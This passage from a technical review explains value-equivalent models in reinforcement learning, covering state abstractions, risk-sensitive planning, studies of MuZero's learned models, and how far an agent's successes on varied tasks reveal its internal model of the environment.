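In these tests, the researchers chose the features by hand. An agent that learns from images has to find them itself, and Alver and Precup suggest two ways to encourage this. One is to let only the value estimates, not the model's prediction errors, shape the agent's internal representation. The other is to vary the irrelevant features during training.

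The researchers tested both methods in a grid with two rooms, where the agent and its goal are in the top room and colored balls drift around in the bottom one. An ordinary agent trained with blue balls did well but failed completely once the balls were removed, even though they could never reach it. An agent trained with both methods, on balls of four colors, did well with no balls, with balls of new colors and with boxes. It also stayed close to optimal when it planned up to 80 steps ahead, while the ordinary agent got much worse as small prediction errors accumulated. In four video games from the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically, the agents ranked in the same order on the full range of levels.

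It is hard to say how much of this came from having a partial model, because the best agent had also seen more varied environments. In Procgen, it trained on 100,000 levels while the others trained on 200 or 500. An agent that used only the first method and had the same training environments as the ordinary agent improved less. Alver and Precup also inferred from behavior that the best agent's model left out the balls. But an agent whose model tracked the balls accurately and whose value estimates ignored them might have passed the same tests.

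### How state abstractions compare

Researchers studied what an agent can safely ignore long before they used the term "value equivalence". A *state abstraction* groups states and treats each group as a single state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought together many earlier proposals and defined five types, according to *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table lists them from the one that preserves most to the one that preserves least.

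| Abstraction | Two states may share a group if they have |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation, or model-irrelevance | the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | the same value for each action, under every policy that treats grouped states alike |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | the same value for each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | the same best action, with the same value |
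| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | the same best action |

Suppose a robot can take the elevator or the stairs. If it acts optimally afterwards, these are worth 9 and 4 points in one state, 9 and 7 in a second, and 5 and 3 in a third. $Q^*$-irrelevance keeps all three states apart because no two have the same pair of values. $a^*$-irrelevance can merge the first two because the elevator is best in both and worth 9 points. $\pi^*$-irrelevance can merge all three because the elevator is always best.

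Different training methods encourage different abstractions. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) notes that a network trained only to predict values can learn a $Q^*$-irrelevance abstraction as a by-product, without a model. The paper relates bisimulation to representations that can predict their own next state. It also describes representations that preserve enough information to predict the agent's next observation, which in the corridor would include the picture.

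A value-equivalent model differs from all of these because it can be wrong about the states it distinguishes. A corridor robot that tracks only its position uses a bisimulation, which leaves out the pictures but predicts position correctly. The value-equivalent model "always floor 3" distinguishes the three floors but predicts the wrong one every time.

### What is lost when the goal changes

The more a model leaves out, the fewer new goals it can serve. If the corridor robot's reward moves from one end of the corridor to the other, a position-only model still has the right transitions, and the robot only needs to plan again. A $Q^*$-irrelevance abstraction may have merged two positions that were equally good for the old goal but are not for the new one. If the new goal is to stop when a certain picture appears, even the position-only model is inadequate because it leaves out the pictures.

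A model can also fail when the rewards stay the same but the agent's attitude to risk changes. Suppose the robot can take the faulty elevator, which yields 0 or 10 points with equal probability, or a staircase that always yields 4. A robot that maximizes its average score takes the elevator, because it yields 5 on average. A cautious robot might subtract a tenth of the variance from the average. The variance of the elevator's payoff is 25, so the elevator scores 2.5 and the stairs, at 4, are better. But in the model "always floor 3" the elevator always yields 5 points, so a cautious robot that plans with this model will take it.

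Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that planning with a proper value-equivalent model is guaranteed to be safe only when the agent's objective depends solely on the expected return and increases with it. They also show that for objectives that give little weight to the best outcomes, there are environments in which an agent planning with such a model loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible return, whatever state it starts in.

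A model that gives the right probability distribution over returns for each policy, not just the right average, is sufficient for planning with any attitude to risk. Learning such a model is impractical, because describing a distribution can take infinitely many numbers. Kastner and colleagues therefore propose matching a few chosen statistics of the return, such as its average and the average of its square. These two determine the variance, so the cautious robot would choose the stairs if its model got both right for every policy.

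They tested the idea with *conditional value at risk*, which at level 0.5 is the average of the worst half of outcomes. In three small environments, models that matched the two statistics led to better plans than proper value-equivalent models did. In a simulated options market, adding such a model to an existing risk-sensitive algorithm improved its results at all levels below about 0.8, while a proper value-equivalent model did poorly at the more cautious levels. The theory does not guarantee these results, because two statistics do not determine the average of the worst outcomes. The new models also outperformed models trained by maximum likelihood, and their advantage grew when the researchers added irrelevant features to the market.

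## What do MuZero's learned models get right and wrong?

MuZero is the best-known agent that plans with a model that has to predict only what planning uses. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero was not given the rules of Go, chess or shogi, but it matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plans with those rules. It also set a record for the average score on 57 Atari games. Several groups have since examined how accurate the models of trained MuZero agents are.

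### How MuZero plans and learns

MuZero consists of three functions, all neural networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The *representation function* $h$ turns the observations so far into a *latent state* $s^0$, an array of numbers. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. Applying $g$ several times in a row is called *unrolling* the model. The *prediction function* $f$ takes a latent state and returns a value $v^k$ and a policy $p^k$, which gives each action a probability.

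To choose a move, MuZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts from the present latent state and moves down the tree until it reaches an action it has not tried there. The dynamics function then supplies a new latent state, the prediction function estimates its value, and the search updates the average value of every action along the path. At each step down the tree, the search takes the action with the highest score

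$$Q(s,a) + c\; p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the action's average value so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy network favors and the search has rarely tried. In this role the network's output is called the *policy prior*.

Suppose two moves have the same estimated value so far, and the prior gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After fifteen visits to the first and one to the second, their bonuses are 0.28 and 0.25, so the search visits the first again. A move with a low prior probability gets many visits only if its estimated value is clearly higher. When the search ends, after 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks an action at random, with more-visited actions more likely to be chosen.

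For training, MuZero stores the games it plays. It picks a moment $t$ from a stored game, encodes the observations up to that point, and unrolls the model for $K = 5$ steps along the actions that the agent really took. The loss is

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real one, $u_{t+k}$ (it is zero at $k=0$). The second compares the predicted value with a target, $z_{t+k}$. In board games, this target is the final result, and in Atari it is the discounted reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the value after those steps. The third compares the predicted policy with $\pi_{t+k}$, the policy the search produced at that point in the game. The last term penalizes large network weights, $\theta$.

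No term in the loss compares the latent state $s^k$ with the observation $o_{t+k}$, or with the latent state that $h$ would compute from it. Later observations affect the loss only through the targets, which were produced by searches that started from those observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent its own internal rules, as long as they lead to accurate planning.

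Even a model that predicts rewards perfectly can therefore describe the state in an arbitrary way. Suppose a robot's cost is its squared distance from a charging station. If the model rotates its whole map around the station, every predicted cost stays the same. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a MuZero-style method may rotate the map differently before and after a step, so that the predicted and encoded states don't match. They also prove that learning from costs alone can lead to near-optimal control, but their proof assumes that the system is linear, random actions generate the data, and every part of the state eventually affects the costs.

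MuZero's own data are much less varied, because they come from an agent trying to win. Training doesn't correct the model's mistakes about actions the agent never takes, so its accuracy on those actions depends on how well the networks generalize from other situations.

### What a low loss guarantees

*Proper Value Equivalence* connects MuZero's loss to the requirement that a model give policies their true values. It starts from a simpler loss, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted values and rewards over the $K$ steps. It then proves that

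$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_t\big] \;\ge\; \big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy, $C$ is a constant, and the average and the norm both weight each state by how often the agent visits it. The right side measures how much $K$ of the model's Bellman updates change the policy's true value function, which stays the same only if the model is proper value equivalent for that policy. Driving the loss to zero would therefore make the model value-equivalent for the current policy, at least in the states that the agent visits.

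The simplified loss omits the policy term and uses squared errors, whereas MuZero's Atari version predicts probability distributions over values and rewards. The proof assumes that the search and the value network give the same value estimates. It also assumes that the network's largest error in any state is at most a constant $g$ times its typical error in the states the agent visits. The paper acknowledges that its derivation leaves out many details of MuZero.

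The bound is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.997, value targets that look five steps ahead and $K=5$, the paper's formula gives a $C$ of more than 18,000, even if $g$ has its minimum value of 1. An average loss of 0.0001 then guarantees only that the error is below about 1.3, in the units of the reward. The real error may be far smaller.

A more basic limit is that the result covers only one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires it to hold for every deterministic policy. The paper tries to narrow this gap by storing some of the agent's past policies and training the model on their values too. This slightly improved the median score across the Atari games.

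(The flaw that Voelcker and colleagues found in MuZero's loss, a penalty on the spread of predicted values, is not a problem here. It affects only models that make random predictions, and the original MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic.)

### How accurate are trained models?

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of trained models. It covered 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, in which the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. All three tasks are deterministic and fully observable, the setting MuZero was designed for.

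Their measure compares the discounted sum of the real rewards for a given state and sequence of actions with the sum the model predicts. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. If the pole stays up for three steps but the model predicts rewards for only the first two, the error with a discount factor of 0.9 is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. To evaluate a policy, the researchers average the predicted and real sums over the action sequences the policy produces.

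The researchers first tested each model on the agent's current policy. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the number of steps, even though they looked no further ahead than the model had been unrolled in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

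They then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole ($2^8 = 256$ sequences) and of four actions in the other two tasks. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behavior had become less varied.

Many of those are sequences no sensible agent would choose, so the researchers also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. An agent can't discover a better policy by planning with a model that gives that policy the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different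 policies to earn different rewards.

The last experiment tested planning directly. The researchers removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of each new position by playing random actions inside the model. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one, pairing each with either the usual policy prior or a uniform prior, which favors no action.

| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
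|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, but far below the true model | Better than the policy network alone, but gains well below those with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone, but gains well below those with the true model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

The comparison with the true model shows that the search method was not the only cause of the failures. But the test was hard. In Lunar Lander, the random play could continue for 128 steps in a model that had been unrolled for only ten steps in training, and random play consists largely of actions that a trained agent would avoid. The failures show that these models cannot replace the environment for an unguided search, but they are weaker evidence about the short, guided searches that MuZero normally runs.

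In both AlphaZero and MuZero, the policy prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves. The experiment also showed that MuZero's prior keeps the search near actions the agent has often taken, where the model is more accurate. In He and colleagues' tests of partly trained Cart Pole agents, searches guided by the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual behavior and had smaller value errors than searches with a uniform prior.

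### What the latent states contain

The accuracy of a model's reward predictions doesn't show what its latent states look like, so some researchers have examined those states directly. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The true state is just the car's position and velocity. They gave MuZero a latent state of only four numbers and plotted where the representation function placed each true state.

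The plot largely preserved the layout of the true states, although nothing in the loss required this, but it was stretched and bent. Two states can have nearly the same position and speed, yet one can be much further from success because the car will just fail to reach the top and have to swing back. The latent space put such states far apart and grouped states that the car could reach quickly from one another.

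The researchers then traced one successful run through the latent space twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and unrolling the model from there. The two paths should describe the same run, but they diverged, and the unrolled states ended up in a different region of the latent space. Repeated experiments gave the same result.

The predictions can be right despite this drift, because the prediction function can learn to interpret two different codes for the same situation. In a further test, the agents received the real state only once every ten steps and relied on the model in between. They still solved Mountain Car, even though their models were unrolled for only three steps during training. However, what the network learns about one code may not carry over to the other.

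de Vries and colleagues therefore tried adding a penalty for the distance between the unrolled and the encoded states. In Mountain Car, agents with this penalty learned faster but reached the same final score. One of them could go 200 steps without a new observation, though this result comes from a single run. In Cart Pole the penalty brought no clear benefit. The researchers suggest that it helps most when rewards are rare, because the ordinary loss then gives the model little to learn from.

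The state of a Go board can't be plotted in three dimensions, so larger games need another method. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into boards or screens. It studied 9×9 Go, Gomoku (where players try to get five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

In the board games, the decoded positions stayed mostly correct for the first few steps of unrolling the model but were blurry by about step 20. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, and small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman blurred or disappeared. Decoding also worked less well for situations from early in training, which the finished agent rarely met.

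In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even when the latent state came directly from the real screen. The agent probably still represents the ball, since it scored about 359 points, which would hardly be possible without tracking it. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out and still reproduce almost the whole image. A missing object in a decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the latent state lacks it.

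A correct decoded image also may not show what an ordinary MuZero agent's latent states contain, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent. Unlike MuZero's ordinary loss, theirs favored latent states that preserved the image. In the Atari games, they also added a penalty for drift. The modified agents played about as well as ordinary ones overall, somewhat better at Go and Ms. Pacman and slightly worse at Breakout and Pong. But similar scores do not show that the two kinds of agent have latent states with the same content.

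In one Gomoku example, MuZero's search ruled out illegal moves in the current position but not in the positions the model predicted. The search tree therefore included stones placed on occupied points and moves made after one side had already won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed close to the true result for about ten moves past the end of the game. The model wrongly let the game continue, but this did little harm because its values still favored the actual winner.

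### How much does planning add?

If MuZero's models are unreliable away from familiar play, its success may depend on something besides searching in them. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. MuZero uses search to produce the targets from which its networks learn, to choose actions while collecting data, and to choose actions after training. The researchers switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

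| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for learning targets only) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Producing learning targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a separate comparison, fully trained agents did only 7.4 percentage points better with search than without it. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, where search after training was crucial. In the other tasks, the policy network had already learned most of what search could add. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found the same in Atari, where MuZero played well even with the policy network alone.

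He and colleagues reported a much larger gain, with agents that searched doing substantially better than their own policy networks in all three tasks. The results differ partly because they compared the two throughout training, while the policy network was still learning to match the search, whereas the 7.4-point gain comes from fully trained agents. The tasks also differed. The gain was not all due to the model, because the ordinary search also uses the value network to judge the positions it reaches. In Breakout, planning no longer beat the policy network once the researchers replaced the value network with random play.

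Poor value estimates can ruin a search even when the model is perfect. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first one, which tries all actions equally and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator. This is probably because the value network had learned little about the results of unusual actions, so it overestimated some bad ones. Breadth-first search considers those actions too and picks whichever has the highest estimate.

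*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in newer algorithms. The researchers compared TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned latent model to control simulated robots, with MR.Q, which learns a similar model but normally does not search. The two models were about equally accurate, but search improved TD-MPC2's scores on nearly all tasks and lowered MR.Q's. The researchers attribute the lower scores to overestimated values for actions that the learned policy would not have chosen. When they trained several value networks and used the lowest estimate, search became useful across more than 50 tasks. An agent that plans badly may therefore have a good model and a poor value function. It may also have too many possibilities to search. Chang and colleagues show that even with a perfect model and perfect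 values, a random search can fail if it looks many steps ahead.

In Go, MuZero's model works well even in searches much longer than those it was trained with. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training, and it still matched AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the gains leveled off at around 100 simulations.

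Guei and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Tree search relies on averages over many positions. In Go, the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so the average over 15 or 30 unrolled positions was more accurate than a typical single prediction. Averaging helps only if the errors go in both directions. In Pong, it made little difference, apparently because the errors mostly went the same way, though they stayed within limits. With thousands of simulations, play continued to improve in Go and Gomoku but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

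### Sufficient in theory, inaccurate in practice

The studies that examined MuZero's learned models date from 2020 to 2024 and mostly used small networks or simple tasks. Many later agents of this type add a loss that ties the unrolled latent states to encoded observations, much like the penalty for drift. Voelcker and colleagues found that agents needed such a loss to achieve more than trivial performance on simulated humanoid robots. Jinke He and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to agents with extra losses, and they suspect that a richer training signal may help a model generalize when data are scarce.

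Tying latent states to observations can also harm learning. *UniZero* (2024), which replaces MuZero's recurrent model with a transformer, tested several designs on Pong. A MuZero with the additional loss learned quickly when it received four successive frames at a time, but failed to learn the game in the time allowed when it received only one. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so a latent state that has to match the encoding of one frame may lose information the agent needs. *UniZero* avoids this by keeping the encoding of each observation separate from the memory of earlier ones.

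MuZero is designed to learn a value-equivalent model, which is all that planning needs, but training may not produce one. It did not in the agents that He and colleagues studied, and their models were furthest from value equivalence for policies unlike the agents' usual behavior. Writers often call MuZero's model "value-equivalent" without saying whether they mean its purpose or its accuracy. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how MuZero's three functions support "value-equivalent planning", which is a fair description of the design.

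## What does success on a set of tasks show?

A MuZero agent can play well even if its model is wrong about moves it rarely makes, and a tester who saw only its scores would miss those errors. The scores are still evidence about the model, because some wrong models would have led to bad play. A tester has to infer which models fit an agent's choices, whereas the theory of value equivalence starts from a purpose and derives which models serve it. The argument below combines that theory with several results about inferring models from choices, and no single paper sets it out in full.

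### Which environments fit the choices?

Suppose a tester sets $N$ tasks in one environment, each with a known reward, and records the agent's policy in each task, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$. Write $J_i(\pi; P')$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ in task $i$ if the environment's transition function were $P'$. The transition functions that fit the agent's choices are

$$\mathcal{C}_N = \Big\{ P' : \; J_i(\pi_i; P') \;\ge\; \max_\pi J_i(\pi; P') - \varepsilon \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N \Big\}.$$

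*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) calls the set of models consistent with an agent's observed behavior the *identified set*. Under each model in this set, everything the agent did would come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score.

If the agent really did well, the true transition function is in this set. If the agent chose its actions by planning well with a model of its own, that model is in the set too, because the choices are near-optimal according to it. The tester can't tell whether the agent's model is the same as the true transition function. The test therefore supports a claim about the agent's model only if the claim is true of every member of the set. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, apply the same standard to claims about single transition probabilities.

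Each new task adds a condition, so the set of models consistent with success either shrinks or stays the same. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the reverse case, where the transitions are known and the agent's reward is not. Each observed optimal policy puts linear constraints on the reward, and the rewards that remain after a series of experiments are those that satisfy every constraint. Constraints on transition functions are also linear when a task lasts one step. In longer tasks they are usually nonlinear, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply.

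This assumes that the tester knows the agent's goal. A robot that prefers the elevator may model the elevator as reliable, or it may just place a high value on where the elevator goes. Levine notes that recovering both the goal and the model from behavior requires further assumptions.

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, use constraints of this kind to learn how patients respond to treatment. They assume that every treatment doctors gave to patients in a given condition was close to the best one, and that every treatment they did not give was worse by at least a fixed margin. The doctors' records then contain some information even about treatments that nobody received. Infinitely many transition functions satisfy the constraints, but the researchers found that nearly all models drawn at random from those the recorded outcomes made plausible would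 violate them.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much information an optimal policy gives about its environment. They assume that all transition functions are equally likely at the start. In an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning which deterministic policy is optimal then gives exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits, for any reward that is not the same in every state. The proof uses the fact that if one policy is optimal in an environment, a second policy becomes optimal when the transition probabilities of the two policies' actions are swapped in every state where they differ. Each of the $m^n$ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments.

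With 10 states and 4 actions, this comes to 20 bits, which rules out all but about one environment in a million. But such an environment has 360 free parameters, so the policy supplies about an eighteenth of a bit per parameter. An optimal policy for a second reward can add at most another 20 bits.

### Choices give inequalities

The faulty elevator shows how much weaker choices are than values as evidence about a model. The elevator stops at floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability, and floors 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 10 and 5 points. A ride has an expected value of 5 points under both the true model and a wrong model in which the elevator always stops at floor 3.

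Suppose the tester offers the robot a choice between the elevator and a sure 4 points. A robot that plans with either model takes the elevator. The tester learns only that

$$10\,p_2 + 5\,p_3 \ge 4,$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the model's probabilities for the three floors. If one picks these probabilities at random, with every combination equally likely, the resulting model passes this test 68 percent of the time. If the tester also forgives mistakes that cost up to 1 point, taking the elevator shows only that the ride is worth at least 3, and 82 percent of models pass.

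Now suppose floor 1 is worth 10 points and the other floors are worth nothing. Under the true model, the ride is still worth 5 points, so a robot using that model takes the elevator. Under the "always floor 3" model, the ride is worth 0, so a robot using that model takes the guaranteed 4 points, and the tester can see the mistake.

Only 8 percent of random models pass both tests. In every model that passes, floor 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, floor 2 between 0.2 and 0.6, and floor 3 at most 0.4. If a robot is known to plan with a model and passes both tests, a tester can claim that its model's probabilities fall within these ranges. The tester can't claim that the model rules out floor 3, even if it does, because a model with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also passes.

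Varying the sure payoff gives more precise information. If the robot takes the elevator when the alternative is 4.9 points but not when it is 5.1, its choices fit only models that assign the ride a value between 4.9 and 5.1, which is 4 percent of them. By halving the interval each time, a tester can determine the value to about 0.01 points with ten offers. Levine describes the same method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. The tester varies the probability of a hidden condition that decides which treatment works, and notes the probability at which the agent switches treatments. At that point the two treatments must look equally good to the agent, which gives an equation for its implicit estimates of their effects.

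Without such variation, even perfect choices on a very large set of questions can leave the probabilities open. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, constructs pairs of environments in which the best answer to every even-odds bet about the future is the same, although some of the events have different probabilities. Someone who bets on rain may put its chance at 0.6 or at 0.9. (Bets with varying thresholds can tell these apart.)

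Precise offers still reveal only the value of the ride, and every model of the form $(t,\ t,\ 1-2t)$ gets that right. The swapped payoffs, 10, 0 and 5, do not help much. The original and swapped payoffs add up to 10 on every floor, so if a robot takes the elevator over a sure 4 points under the swapped payoffs, we learn only that it values the ride at no more than 6 under the original ones. This narrows the interval from the other side, but the model "always floor 3" still leads to the right choice under both sets of payoffs, whatever the sure alternative. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that, in tests that alter a system's inputs to find out which ones it uses, making one kind of alteration more precise never replaces a second, independent kind.

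In tasks with several steps, where the agent starts also matters. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) compares a state in which two actions are worth 4 and 7 points with one in which they are worth 0 and 3. An agent that starts in either state should pick the second action, which is better by 3 points in both. The first state's higher value matters only when the agent chooses earlier which of the two states to go to. A planner that treats the two states as one makes the right choice in both, but has no reason to go to the first rather than the second.

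### A stored table can pass

An agent may also pass without using a model to plan. A program could store a table of the sure payoffs from 0.1 to 10, with "elevator" as the choice for those below 5 and "sure payoff" for the rest. The tester could work out the value of the ride from this program's choices as easily as from a planner's.

In this sense the table carries information about the elevator. Someone who knows the payoffs and knows that the choices are good can work out from the table that a ride is worth about 5 points. But the program itself can't predict where the elevator will stop, and it has no line for the task in which floor 1 is worth 10 points. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that certain capable agents have a world model encoded in their policy, but not that the agents use it, for example to plan. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the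 form an internal model must take. A pass therefore shows what information the policy carries, but not that the agent contains and uses a separate predictor.

An agent is less likely to be using a table when the task family is large. If each floor and the sure alternative can be worth any whole number of points from 0 to 10, there are $11^4 = 14{,}641$ tasks. A complete table needs a line for each one, while a planner needs only three probabilities and a little arithmetic. An agent too small to store the table must be using a method that takes less memory. But this argument requires knowing the agent's size, which we can't tell from its behavior.

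A model can pass some tests without even a table. The fixed rule "always take the elevator" passes both elevator tests above, so the tester should include tasks in which the sure payoff is better, such as a sure 6 points against the original ride. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* recommends calculating in advance what score a policy would get if it ignored its input. On the paper's full set of such tests, three models that answer questions about video all scored far below that baseline, and none could be distinguished from the same model told to ignore the video.

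A tester who infers a model from an agent's choices also needs outside evidence that the choices were good. Suppose a robot takes a sure 4 points instead of the elevator. It loses 1 point on average by this mistake, but the choice would be right if the elevator stopped at floor 1 with probability 0.7 and at floor 2 with probability 0.3. A tester who assumed that the robot was competent would infer a set of environments that excludes the real one. Lu and colleagues prove that for any agent that does badly on a set of goals, there is a wrong transition function under which the same behavior would count as good. If the robot plans well, the tester's set may correctly describe its mistaken model, but it isn't reliable evidence about the elevator.

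### How many tasks does it take to find a mistake?

The elevator tests were designed to reveal particular errors. Testers often draw tasks at random instead, and may then miss the ones that matter. Suppose a certain transition, such as where the stairs lead, affects the best choice in 1 percent of the tasks in a family. The probability that 100 independently drawn tasks all miss it is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

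If a transition matters in 1 percent of tasks, the tester needs 299 randomly drawn tasks ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99$, rounded up) for a 95 percent chance of including at least one where it matters. For 40 such transitions, about 670 tasks are enough for a 95 percent chance of covering all of them.

An agent may pass a relevant task even if its model is wrong, because a wrong probability can still lead to the right action, as "always floor 3" did when the alternative was 4 points. If only a third of the relevant tasks would expose a particular error, the tester needs about 900 tasks instead of 299.

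By the same calculation, an agent that would fail at least 1 percent of the tasks in the family has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 in a row. A tester who sees 299 straight passes can therefore be fairly confident that the agent would fail fewer than 1 percent of tasks drawn in the same way. The agent could still be seriously wrong about any transition that rarely affects whether it passes.

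Correlated tasks cover less than the same number of independent ones because they repeat one another. Suppose the 100 tasks consist of ten groups of ten, and the tasks in each group use the same route through the building, so either all ten depend on the stairs or none does. The tester has made only ten independent draws, and the probability of missing the stairs rises to $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. To have a 95 percent chance of including them, the tester now needs 299 groups, or 2,990 tasks.

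Tasks can also be too similar to those the agent trained on. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that passes its test because the test problems reuse the algebraic forms and substitutions of the training problems. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal the weakness.

Random tests are better at catching errors in transitions that many tasks share. Lu and colleagues point out that success at web tasks often depends on a single step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. If half of all tasks require logging in, five random tasks have a 97 percent chance of including at least one that does. The errors that random testing misses mostly involve rare situations, and some of those errors are harmless.

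### Does a difference matter if no task reveals it?

One might object that the difference between two models doesn't matter if they lead to the same choices in every task. Grimm and colleagues call value-equivalent models "functionally identical" for anyone interested only in the policies and functions used to define the equivalence. Nayebi similarly observes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

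The objection is right for a fixed task family. If a robot will only ride the elevator for the original or the swapped payoffs, its owner loses nothing when the robot plans with "always floor 3".

The objection fails once someone uses the agent for other tasks. Suppose the robot must now deliver something to floor 3, which is worth 10 points, and the alternative is still a sure 4. According to "always floor 3", taking the elevator is certain to earn 10 points. In reality the elevator never stops there, so the robot gives up 4 points every time, despite its perfect record on the earlier tasks.

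A change in the environment can have the same effect even if the goal stays fixed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects its patients' recovery and how recovery is associated with blood pressure. Treatment 0 works for 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 percent, so the system prefers treatment 1. It is then used for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

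The paper constructs two causal models that agree on everything observed among the original patients. Their predictions for the new patients are very different:

| | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for | Preferred treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% | 0 |

An observer who has seen only the original patients can't tell which model the system uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. This is true even though the observer knows the outcomes of both treatments, which the choices alone wouldn't reveal.

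Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much the observations still rule out. Across all models that fit, the advantage of treatment 1 for the new patients lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. This range is 120 points wide, twice the 60 percent share of original patients whose blood pressure was at the other level. If that share had been 10 percent, the range would have been only 20 points wide, because the new situation would have been close to one the observer had seen.

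Observing the system in more environments can narrow the range of decisions it might make. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its past behavior can't rule out any decision.

Someone who plans to use an agent for new tasks can check whether the models that fit its past choices agree about those tasks. Benac and colleagues do this with their treatment data. They draw many transition functions that satisfy the constraints and use them to predict which new rewards their plans will work well for. Where the models disagree, different evidence is needed. When logged data can't show what other actions would have led to, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends returning the system to the same starting point and trying those actions.

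## Does success on many goals require an accurate model?

Each task an agent completes rules out the models that would have made it fail. If the tasks are varied enough, they might rule out every seriously wrong model, and then only an agent with accurate information about its environment could succeed on all of them. Researchers have tried to prove such results since at least 1970.

### The good regulator theorem

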